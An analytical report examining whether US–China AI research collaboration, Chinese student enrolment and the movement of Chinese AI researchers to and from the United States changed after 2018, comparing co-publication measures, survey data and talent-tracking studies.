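Trump changed direction and said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as were in the country. That angered some of his supporters. In July 2026, just after Trump had accused China of stealing American voter files, the Fox News opinion piece *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* called universities an enormous opportunity for espionage and demanded major cuts.

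That month the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule limiting foreign students to a fixed stay of at most four years. Existing rules let them stay for as long as their studies lasted. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the administration said the change would reduce visa fraud and strengthen national security, while legal experts condemned it. The limit would have been a particular problem for AI researchers, because the median American doctorate in mathematics or computer science takes 5.7 years. A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September, before it took effect, according to CGTN's *US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists* (2026). The lawsuit continues.

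In October 2026 the department also proposed charging universities when they recommend foreign students for Optional Practical Training. This scheme lets foreign graduates work in the United States for a year after their degree, or three years in technical subjects. A university would have to pay $70,000 the first time it recommended a student and $30,000 for an extension. About 61,500 Chinese graduates were on the scheme in 2025/26. Few universities would probably pay such sums, so the fee could close the usual route from an American degree to an American job.

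### Chinese enrolment in 2026

The main annual survey counted 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in 2025/26, including graduates on the work scheme (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*). The number has fallen every year since its peak of about 373,000 in 2019/20 (凤凰网, 2026, *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国*).

Undergraduates account for most of the decline. Their number halved over those six years, from about 148,000 to 74,594, while the number of graduate students fell 17%, from about 137,000 to 114,043. Proclamation 10043 exempts undergraduates, so it cannot have directly caused the drop in their numbers. It may have added to a general sense that Chinese students were unwelcome, but the pandemic, cost and better universities at home are at least as plausible explanations.

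Those who still come are more likely to study subjects close to AI. Mathematics and computer science now account for 23.3% of Chinese students, while the share in business has dropped from 29% to 10.7%, according to 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026). The 23.3% is roughly 59,000 students at all levels.

The latest falls extend beyond China. The number of Chinese graduate students fell by 5% in 2025/26, while the number from India fell by 34%, although Proclamation 10043 does not apply to Indians. Nearly all of the recent loss was at master's level. Across all nationalities, the number of master's students fell by 22%, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3%.

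Doctoral enrollment may soon fall. At 42 leading research universities, 11% fewer new doctoral students of all nationalities enrolled in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. The universities' association blamed cuts and delays in federal research funding, which left departments unable to promise students several years of support. In August 2026, about 23,000 fewer Chinese students entered the United States on student visas than in August 2024. An early survey of more than 800 institutions found that the number of foreign graduate students fell by another 15% that autumn.

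## Did American and Chinese researchers write fewer AI papers together?

American and Chinese researchers did not clearly write fewer AI papers together, at least up to 2021, when the best counts end. The number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it had almost stopped growing by then. AI research as a whole was still growing quickly, so joint papers probably made up a shrinking share of it. In science generally, the number of joint papers began to fall around 2020.

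### Count, share and chance

The number of joint papers shows how much the two countries work together, but it tends to rise whenever the field grows. Dividing it by the total number of papers gives the joint share, which corrects for that growth.

The number of joint papers and their share of all papers can move in opposite directions. WIRED reported in January 2026 that 134 of the 4,497 papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 were joint, compared with 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The count rose by 5%, but the conference had 18% more papers, so the joint share fell from 2.98% to 2.67%. Both changes are too small to show a trend. Chance alone could easily move the count by a dozen or more papers from one year to the next, and it could also explain the fall in the share.

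The share of joint papers also depends on whether the total is Chinese or American research. If Chinese researchers publish far more papers with each other, joint papers become a smaller share of Chinese research even if nobody has stopped working with Americans. The share of American research that is joint may not change.

Neither measure shows whether researchers in the two countries favour or avoid each other. Two very large countries would write many papers together even if their researchers picked foreign partners at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) gives an example of how size affects these comparisons, using smaller countries. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. But the 52 papers were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's, so France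 was a much more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

A third measure therefore compares the number of joint papers with the number that chance would produce. Roughly:

expected joint papers = (American collaborations × Chinese collaborations) ÷ (all countries' collaborations added together)

Suppose American institutions have 4,000 international collaborations in a year, Chinese institutions have 3,000, and the totals for all countries add up to 40,000. The number of joint papers expected by chance is 300. If the real number is 250, the two countries work together 17% less than expected. Suppose that ten years later the three figures are 8,000, 12,000 and 96,000. The expected number is now 1,000. If the real number is 600, joint papers have more than doubled but are 40% below the expected number.

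### The count rose, then levelled off

Stanford HAI's AI Index has the longest-running public count of joint US–Chinese AI papers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) puts the 2021 total at about 10,470, roughly four times as many as in 2010. Britain and China, the next most productive pair, wrote about 4,130. But the US–Chinese total grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth since 2010.

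A year earlier, the same index had reported a slight fall, from a peak in 2019 to 9,660 joint papers in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022). The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* linked the drop to rising tensions, but Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the index's steering committee, said it might only reflect a lag in the data.

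He was probably right, because databases can take until the middle of the following year to record most of a year's papers, and the 2022 edition came out in March. The 2023 edition added about 800 joint papers to the 2021 figure. The 2020 figure seems to have changed much less, from "above 10,000" to about 10,250, as one would expect if the 2022 edition had been missing the most recent papers. In the revised series, joint papers increased every year, with no peak in 2019.

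Lag does not explain all the differences between the editions. The later edition also searched for AI papers in Chinese, and it reported fourfold growth since 2010 where the earlier one had reported fivefold, so the figure for 2010 must have gone up too.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, also found that joint US–Chinese AI papers rose slightly, by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. It contrasted this with an analysis by Japanese government researchers, who found that joint papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, reportedly the first drop in 28 years. AI therefore seemed to be an exception to the general decline. CSET runs the observatory and also supplies the AI Index's data, so this finding does not independently confirm the AI Index.

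The United States and China were still each other's main partners in AI several years later. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, describes an analysis of papers from 2000 to 2024 which found that China was the strongest collaborator of AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate on AI safety more than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, though most AI safety papers are by Americans with no foreign co-author.

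However, ranking first is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The United States and China publish so much AI research that they could halve their joint work and still publish more together than Britain and China do, at least by the 2021 figures.

### The joint share probably fell

Joint AI papers grew by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, while AI journal articles worldwide grew by 14.8%. Conference papers had become less common since 2019, which offsets some of that growth, but the joint share of the world's AI papers very likely still fell in 2021. Since 2010, the share had risen from about 1.3% to 2.1%, based on the index's totals.

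The change is easier to see in Chinese research. In *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, a paper for the US National Science Foundation, Boothby and Schneider calculated what share of each country's AI papers had a co-author in any other country. For China, the share rose from 7% in 2009 to 23% in 2015, then fell to 16% in 2022. For the United States, it rose from 24% in 2003 to 39% in 2022.

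Chinese AI research was already becoming less international three years before the China Initiative began, though these figures cover all foreign partners and so don't show how much of the decline involved Americans. Growth in China's domestic research probably explains much of the decline. China published 42,524 AI papers in 2022, more than three times as many as the United States. From 2017 to 2022, 41% of Chinese AI papers were collaborations between Chinese institutions, the highest proportion among the six largest producers. Min and colleagues also concluded that China's AI research had grown mainly through its own efforts, with foreign partners playing a secondary role.

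More recent data suggest that Chinese researchers are still moving away from international collaboration, while those in Britain, Germany and the United States have steadily expanded it (Chuang, 2026, *China's research ties weaken*). American researchers may therefore be replacing some Chinese partners with partners from other countries, although they could also be adding new partners without giving up existing ones.

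### Joint work compared with chance

Gallo and colleagues found that the United States and China had collaborated on AI research less than expected by chance since at least 2000, and that the gap widened through 2021, when their data ended. They used nearly two million AI papers from OpenAlex, a free database of scientific publications, to build a network of countries for each year, in which every joint paper strengthened the link between two countries.

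For each year, Gallo and colleagues then generated 500 random networks. On average, each country kept its real number of international collaborations and its real number of partner countries, but everything else was as random as possible. They used the average strength of the US–Chinese link in these networks as the expected number of joint papers. They subtracted this from the actual number and divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the link's strength varied across the random networks. A negative score means fewer joint papers than expected.

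The score for the United States and China fell even as the number of joint papers rose. The two countries have been the pair with the most joint AI papers since 2008, but the number expected by chance was higher and grew faster. Papers from each country also cited the other's work more over time, but these citations fell further below the number expected by chance. Two other ways of generating the random networks gave the same result.

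Over the same two decades, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved closer to both. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, including Pakistan and Vietnam.

The evidence from Gallo and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that the two countries "are holding back" on working together. In a random network, all possible partners are equally easy to find, but real researchers mostly work with people they already know. If Chinese-born scientists in the United States are the main link, the number of joint papers can grow only as fast as that group and the time its members have for joint work. China's other international work could easily grow faster without anyone avoiding Americans.

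The largest AI producers all tended to move apart. Even Britain, Germany, France and Italy did not have unusually strong ties among themselves, though they are not scientific rivals in the way the United States and China are. Some of the widening gap between the United States and China may therefore be typical of big research systems that have enough partners at home and many smaller neighbours. The gap also began to widen long before 2018, which limits how much of it the China Initiative could explain.

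Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) date the break much later. They studied 1.4 million AI papers published from 2000 to 2025 and listed in Web of Science, a commercial database. In their account, Western countries led the global network until 2009, China rose to become a second centre from 2010 to 2016, and collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021 despite political strain. From 2022 the network began to split in two, a phase they call "strategic bifurcation".

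The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because collaboration can reach its highest absolute level while falling further below what chance predicts, as in the example above. The last period in Zhang and colleagues' study matters most because it includes years covered by the AI Index but not by Gallo and colleagues' data. But the result for that period describes the shape of the whole network. A network can divide into two groups because each country is adding other partners, even if American and Chinese researchers write the same number of papers together.

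### The decline in other sciences

The evidence for an actual fall is much stronger in science as a whole. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) found that joint US–Chinese papers fell from 2.71% of the world's output in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. The proportion of Chinese papers with an American co-author fell from 12% to 8% between 2016 and 2021, while the proportion with a European co-author held steady.

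Wagner and Cai took their data in January 2022, so many papers from 2021 were missing. This matters less than it did for the AI Index's count, because missing papers lower a share only if joint papers enter the database more slowly than others. Later data also show a decline. An analysis by the publisher Springer Nature, described in Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, found that the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell by 6.4% between 2017 and 2023, the largest decline for any partner country in the analysis. The 6.4% almost certainly means percentage points, given how far the share had already fallen in Wagner and Cai's data.

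Sources disagree about when collaboration peaked. The Quincy Institute puts the peak in 2017, but the Japanese analysis implies that joint papers were still increasing in 2020. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, puts it in 2019. ASPI looked at more than seven million papers on 74 technologies it considers critical. In 2016, nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields involved American scientists. The proportion has since fallen to just over a quarter, while China has built up research ties with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

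ASPI gives a US–Chinese paper less weight if it also has authors from other countries, so a paper by one American and one Chinese scientist counts for more than one with three German authors as well. This sensibly keeps very large international projects from dominating the figures, but it means that ASPI's totals are not simple counts of papers.

AI was less of an exception to the general decline than the observatory's finding suggests. Wagner and Cai also broke their results down by field. In computer science, the share of the world's papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers fell between 2020 and 2021, while China's joint share with Europe rose. That fits the AI Index well, since American and Chinese researchers were writing slightly more AI papers together, but probably not enough to keep up with the growth of the field.

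Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, measured the share of natural science papers with an author in the United States or China that had authors in both. This share rose very quickly from about 2000, then fell after 2019. It did not fall for any other pair of the five scientific powers in the study (the other three were the EU, Britain and Japan).

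This seems to contradict Gallo and colleagues, who used the same database and found the two countries moving apart from the start. The results differ mostly because the studies compare joint papers with different things. Kitajima and Okamura compare them with everything the two countries publish, including purely domestic work, while Gallo and colleagues compare them with how often each country works with foreign researchers. Before 2019, joint papers were a growing share of both countries' output, but their international work as a whole was growing faster. Kitajima and Okamura also cover all the natural sciences, while Gallo and colleagues cover only AI.

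### Why the numbers disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how collaboration is calculated. Suppose the United States publishes 100 papers a year while China's output grows from 100 to 400, and ten papers a year are joint throughout. Several common measures would show a steep decline in collaboration, even though the number of joint papers has not changed. For simplicity, ASPI's figure below leaves out its weighting of authors and divides the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' outputs (the square root of their product).

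| Measure | China publishes 100 papers | China publishes 400 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of joint papers | 10 | 10 |
| Share of American papers | 10% | 10% |
| Share of Chinese papers | 10% | 2.5% |
| ASPI's "collaboration intensity" | 10% | 5% |
| Overlap, as in Kitajima and Okamura | 5.3% | 2.0% |

ASPI says that by its intensity measure, collaboration is falling back to its 2005 level. Some of that fall would have happened without any loss of joint work, because China's share of the world's output in these technologies rose from 13% to nearly 40% over the same period. But ASPI's weighted count also fell after 2019, which China's growth cannot explain.

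For AI, the choice of database matters just as much.

| Study | Where the AI papers came from | Number of AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (2023 edition) | Several merged databases, including preprints and papers in Chinese | 496,010 in 2021 |
| Boothby and Schneider | Journals and conferences in Scopus | 123,402 in 2022 |
| Gallo and colleagues | OpenAlex | 1,992,760 from 1990 to 2021 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science | 1.4 million from 2000 to 2025 |

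Counts of joint papers differ so much between sources that a trend within one source is much more reliable than a comparison between two. By Boothby and Schneider's figures, American institutions published about 4,900 AI papers with foreign co-authors in 2022. Even if all of those had Chinese co-authors, the total would be less than half the number of US–Chinese papers the AI Index counted for 2021. Two figures from Georgetown are also hard to reconcile. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) used the observatory's data to report more than 46,000 joint AI papers in the past decade, but the AI Index has almost 21,000 for 2020 and 2021 alone. The two probably define AI research differently.

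Many studies of science as a whole leave out conference papers, which makes them less useful for measuring collaboration in AI. Wagner and Cai counted only journal articles and reviews. A study of NeurIPS does include conference papers, but it covers a small and very selective part of the field. NeurIPS may also become a less reliable measure after the 2026 sanctions dispute described in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

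Results from the top conferences also differ between branches of AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. It found that international collaboration in machine learning was relatively concentrated, while collaboration with industry was shrinking. The concentration could reflect strong links between the United States and China or between other countries. The study is better evidence that "AI" is too broad a category, since growth in computer vision, for example, could hide a fall in machine learning.

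Papers that count as joint only because one author has addresses in both countries have probably become rarer. The number of researchers with both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis cited by Scientific American. Wagner and Cai also found that authors with addresses in both countries appeared on a smaller share of joint papers.

When a professor in Texas stops listing a second address in Wuhan, the professor's papers no longer count as joint unless another author works in China. The change may reflect a real loss, such as the closing of a laboratory in Wuhan, or only a difference in what the professor writes on the paper. American funders had started to compare publications with grant applications, which gave researchers a good reason to stop listing a second job even if the work continued. The fall in joint papers may therefore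 overstate the fall in contact. It is unclear by how much, because that depends on how many of these papers had no other author in China.

Company research can make a count of joint papers too high or too low. A database that assigns all of Microsoft's papers to the United States will count work between the company's Beijing laboratory and Chinese universities as US–Chinese collaboration. But companies also keep much of their research private, and their share of important work has grown. Stanford HAI counted 32 significant machine-learning models from industry in 2022 and only three from universities. A count of papers can therefore miss a growing part of AI research, including unpublished collaboration between companies.

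The definition of China also varies. Wagner and Cai treated Hong Kong as separate, so a paper by researchers at Stanford and a Hong Kong university did not count as a joint US–Chinese paper. Gallo and colleagues also listed Hong Kong as one of China's foreign partners. Hong Kong's universities have many AI researchers who work with colleagues abroad. Including them would raise the count, but it would affect the trend only if their collaborations changed at a different rate from those of mainland researchers.

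### Are joint papers better?

AlShebli and colleagues found that joint AI papers tend to draw more citations than comparable papers, although American-led ones gained this advantage only in the last years before 2021. If working together causes the difference, the field loses something with every joint paper that researchers don't write. The loss could be much smaller if the difference mostly reflects which scientists and projects attract foreign partners.

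Selection is a serious possibility. Wagner and Cai note that international papers in general draw more citations and tend to involve elite researchers, who would probably write highly cited papers whoever they worked with. Comparing papers by the same senior author, as AlShebli and colleagues did, accounts for differences between researchers but not for their choice of projects. Researchers are probably less willing to work across a 12-hour time difference for a minor result. No comparison of finished papers can fully rule out this kind of selection.

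Joint papers may also draw more citations because more people know about them. Gallo and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI papers cite each other less than chance would predict, so a paper by authors in one country can easily go unnoticed in the other. Researchers who write a joint paper have colleagues, former students and conference audiences in both countries. This could also explain why American-led papers gained their advantage so late. By 2021 China published about 40% of the world's AI journal articles, so a Chinese co-author could make far more potential citers aware of a paper than in 2000.

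Wider readership is a benefit of collaboration, since a useful method does more good if researchers in both countries know about it. But citation counts cannot separate wider readership from better research.

The average advantage would also be a poor measure of what is lost when collaboration declines, because researchers choose which collaborations to give up. Someone worried about an investigation might drop a minor project and keep the most valuable partnership, in which case the missing papers would have been less important than the typical joint paper. But if the most prominent scientists were the most exposed to investigation, as colleagues might have concluded from the cases against Chen and Lieber, the missing papers could have been among the best.

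## Did Chinese AI researchers leave the United States or stop coming?

Most leading Chinese AI researchers stayed in the United States after 2018. Of 100 who worked or studied at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. The bigger change was the growing share of China's best AI researchers who stayed in China. The number coming to America may not have fallen, because China was also producing far more AI researchers than before.

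### Departures across the sciences

The main evidence on departures covers all fields, not just AI. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) used the addresses on scientific papers to identify scientists of Chinese descent who had left the United States. They searched the publication database Microsoft Academic Graph for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames and kept those whose first paper gave a US address. They counted scientists as having left for China if they had published from a Chinese institution and no longer used a US address. They dated each departure to the year of the scientist's first paper after the last one with a US address.

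Someone who earned a doctorate at Stanford, published from there until 2018 and then published only from Tsinghua would count as a departure in 2019. Someone who published a first paper in Beijing, spent 20 years at Stanford and then went back would not appear at all.

The final version of the study, published in 2023, also counted moves to other countries. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that 19,955 scientists left the United States between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, and departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%, so moves there roughly quadrupled over the period, while moves to all other countries nearly doubled.

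Departures had been rising for years, so the 75% is a less sharp break than it sounds. The growth rates below compare the four years before 2017 with the four years after, using the 2022 version's counts of moves to China by year and field.

| Moves from the US to China | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | Growth 2013–17 | Growth 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 97 | 175 | 298 | 80% | 70% |
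| Mathematics and physical science | 211 | 341 | 639 | 62% | 87% |
| Life science | 253 | 348 | 478 | 38% | 37% |
| Social sciences and others | 28 | 50 | 75 | 79% | 50% |
| All fields | 589 | 914 | 1,490 | 55% | 63% |

After 2017, growth in moves to China clearly sped up only in mathematics and physical science. In engineering and computer science, the group that includes AI, it slowed slightly, from 80% to 70%, but counts this small vary from year to year, so the difference means little. There is no sign of a sudden exodus in this group, at least up to 2021. However, AI and machine learning are only two of the group's dozens of specialities, which also include mining and petroleum engineering.

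In the final version, life scientists were the largest group to leave, with more than 1,000 leaving in 2021. Because that count includes all destinations, many of these scientists must have gone somewhere other than China.

The departure figures for the last few years of data are probably a little too high. A scientist who published from Beijing in 2021 and from Boston again in 2022 counts as having left, because the data end in 2021. A similar absence in 2012 would not count, because the data would include the later Boston paper. Papers also take time to appear, so some people who seem to have left in 2019 had probably moved before the China Initiative started.

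These figures are also counts of people, and the number of Chinese-born scientists in the United States was growing, so departures would have increased somewhat even if each scientist had been no more likely to leave. Xie and colleagues describe the number who returned as very small relative to the whole group. In 2020, American universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to students from China. If they stayed at the earlier rate of about 87%, that one year added around 5,000 scientists, nearly twice the number who left for all countries combined in 2021.

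Still, some of those who left were prominent. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and machine learning research at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Xie and colleagues mention an article, widely shared on Chinese social media, that thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending scientists like Zhu home. The article shows how people in China understood his move, but it is not Zhu's own account of why he went.

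Newspapers still report such moves. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first plant identification app. A list like this cannot show whether departures are becoming more common, because it leaves out the scientists who stayed.

### Thinking about leaving

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The Justice Department dropped the charges against Gang Chen and closed the China Initiative during those months.

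| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as a researcher, or are unsure | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Have considered avoiding federal grants (past and current recipients only) | 45% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome | 35% |

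The 72% that people often quote as the share who felt unsafe combines 51% who said they felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. The 45% covers only academics who had held a federal grant. Among all respondents, 34% had considered avoiding such grants. The 61% counts everyone who had thought about moving to any country. Slightly under half had considered Asia, and about as many had considered somewhere else.

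The two most common reasons for feeling unsafe were government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%). Of those who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, a plausible worry after the cases against Hu and Chen.

Academics in engineering and computer science were more likely than mathematicians and physical scientists to feel unsafe, to fear doing research and to consider avoiding federal grants, but no more likely to think about moving abroad. Junior academics were the most likely to consider leaving. Senior academics were more inclined to avoid grants, perhaps because a full professor with a house and a laboratory would find it harder to move abroad than to give up a grant.

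The survey probably exaggerates how common these fears were. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which began in response to Chen's arrest, distributed it through its members and 11 professional and alumni associations. The response rate is unknown. Academics who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and respondents who knew the survey's purpose may have tailored their answers to it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Engineers and computer scientists were also overrepresented, at about twice their share in the census.

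Xie and colleagues are somewhat reassured by two other surveys with similar results. University of Michigan researchers sent one of them to members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities, and 32% responded. Of those respondents, 59% did not feel safe, slightly more than in Xie and colleagues' sample. But only 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46% in Xie and colleagues' sample, and 28% had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34%. The fear looks real and widespread, but plans to leave may have been less common than the headline figure suggests.

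A professor may also consider offers for years but stay because of children at school, a spouse's job or a preference for living in America. The 61% figure is therefore better evidence of how these academics felt about their working conditions than of how many would leave.

### Leading AI researchers mostly stayed

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) returned to a sample that the Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, had collected for its Global AI Talent Tracker. The institute had randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and traced the careers of their 675 authors. Exactly 100 of those authors had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution.

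Sheehan and Zhuang used personal websites, LinkedIn and similar sources to find out where the 100 researchers were in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, three were at institutions in other countries, and 87 remained at American ones. Of those 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

This result contradicts the idea that Chinese AI researchers left in large numbers. With a sample of only 100, the true share who moved to Chinese institutions could be anywhere from about 5% to 18% because of sampling error, but even 18% is a small minority over six turbulent years. The method could also miss some moves to China, because Sheehan and Zhuang classified people by where their employer had its headquarters. Someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed.

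The ten who went to Chinese institutions were unusually successful. Five became professors at top Chinese universities, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology companies. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. A count of departures weights Yang's return the same as any other, although it probably mattered more to the AI industry than dozens of others would have.

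Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, in four years rather than the usual six or so. He had good reasons to stay in the United States, since Apple wanted to hire him and he could have become a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, later recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. The Straits Times describes him as returning to China after the doctorate, while Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot. Whichever is right, his known reason for returning was that he wanted to start a company, not that he feared investigation.

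New PhD graduates can move much more easily than established professors. CSET found that over 90% of Chinese AI graduates were still in America five years after their doctorates. This rate showed no sign of falling through 2018, according to a New York Times article that CSET quotes. But because the rate is measured five years after graduation, these figures probably describe people who graduated by about 2013. They are a good baseline but provide almost no evidence about students who graduated during the China Initiative.

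The Carnegie sample partly fills this gap because it includes people who were still students in 2019. But Carnegie doesn't report their results separately, and students who had a paper at NeurIPS before graduating were exceptionally strong, so American employers would have tried hard to keep them.

### A growing share never came

Most leading Chinese researchers in America stayed, but many more began to appear at institutions in China. Two studies have tracked where top AI researchers of all nationalities work.

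| Study | Year | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson Institute | 2019 | 11% | 59% |
| Paulson Institute | 2022 | 28% | 42% |
| Carnegie China | 2022 | 27.1% | 46.4% |
| Carnegie China | 2025 | 40.6% | 34.2% |

The Carnegie China figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which attributes the shift to Chinese researchers increasingly choosing to work in China. Stan (2026) adds in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking University and Tsinghua now rank highest among workplaces. Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the top group, so Europe also lost ground, although it had no equivalent of the China Initiative.

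Most of the change in these percentages seems to have come from China training more researchers, which could have produced the same change even if nobody had moved from America to China. In 2019, 29% of the NeurIPS authors in the Paulson sample had a first degree from China, and by 2022 nearly half did.

China-educated researchers at American institutions made up about 16% of all authors in the sample in both 2019 and 2022. In 2019, they were 27% of the researchers at American institutions, which had 59% of all authors. By 2022, they were 38% of the American group, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, while the American share of all authors had fallen to 42%. Their numbers had kept pace with a growing field, and American institutions depended on them more than before.

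The number of China-educated AI researchers in the United States fell relative to the number in China. In 2019, 56% of the China-educated authors worked or studied at American institutions. The same calculation gives about a third for 2022.

The trend continued after 2022. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis in The Economist of the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where half of the researchers had begun their careers in China. Nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China, more than double the share in 2019. About three-fifths had also continued their studies there.

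So roughly 15% of all researchers at the conference had started in China and were working abroad. NeurIPS accepted almost four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Even if only half of that 15% were in the United States, there were probably more China-educated NeurIPS authors there in 2025 than in 2019.

This does not prove that new researchers kept arriving at the old rate, because the trackers count everyone who is in a country in a given year, including those who came long ago. Many of the Chinese authors in America in 2025 may have arrived before 2018 and published their first NeurIPS paper later. The trackers also use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so they count a Chinese citizen who went to college in California as American.

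The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved there from the United States. China has offered foreign scientists a special visa and generous grants, but its AI workforce has grown mainly because Chinese researchers stay.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

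DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, is an example of what researchers can now do without going abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex data to trace the affiliations of researchers on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had one for just a year.

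In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution examined seven papers and 356 authors and found similar results. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been at an American one. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

The Hoover Institution's data cannot support its claim that this was partly an American failure to retain talent. Everyone in the study had contributed to papers from a Chinese company, so naturally most of those who had been in America had gone back. Similarly, a study of staff at Google's headquarters would find that nearly all the Chinese researchers there had stayed in the United States. Measuring retention requires starting with people who were in America and tracking where they went, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

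DeepSeek is better evidence that a company can build a leading AI model mostly with people trained in China. Its V3 paper has 197 authors, but 30 of them labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance, so percentages based on the whole group don't describe only researchers. The core group was somewhat more international. Among the 28 authors with known affiliations who worked on all five of the original papers, half had spent time at institutions outside China.

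The database can also overstate or understate how many researchers have American experience. The American institutions it lists for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug company Pfizer. Some of these links probably belong to other scientists with the same names. But someone who took a master's degree in America without publishing anything would look as if they had never left China.

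Most importantly, neither version shows a change over time. It is not known how many researchers like DeepSeek's would have gone to the United States ten years earlier, or how many of those who stayed in China ever applied to an American university.

### Fewer new arrivals?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year. These figures cover all nationalities, so they do not measure Chinese arrivals specifically.

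Together, the two percentages mean that for every 100 people who came in 2017, about 55 came in the year before last and 11 in the last year. About half of the total drop happened in the last year, long after the Justice Department closed the China Initiative.

The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies AI talent outside China by its output, such as papers, datasets and new models. The report's detailed section on these people charts net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. For the United States, the 12-month average fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, which could mean that fewer people came, more left, or both. The 89% and 80% may also refer to net flow, since it is the only measure of movement in the section.

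The United States still gained slightly more AI talent than it lost in 2025. Canada had a strong inflow around 2020 but was losing people by 2025, which suggests that some of the slowdown was not specific to the United States. The latest figures may rise as Zeki finds people who moved recently, as the AI Index's count of joint papers for 2021 did a year later.

The Zeki data have a more basic weakness for Chinese researchers, most of whom came to America as students, often before they had published anything. A method that identifies people by their output would probably first record these students as AI researchers when they were already in the United States, and so miss their move. If Chinese students stopped coming, much of the loss might not show up as a fall in arrivals.

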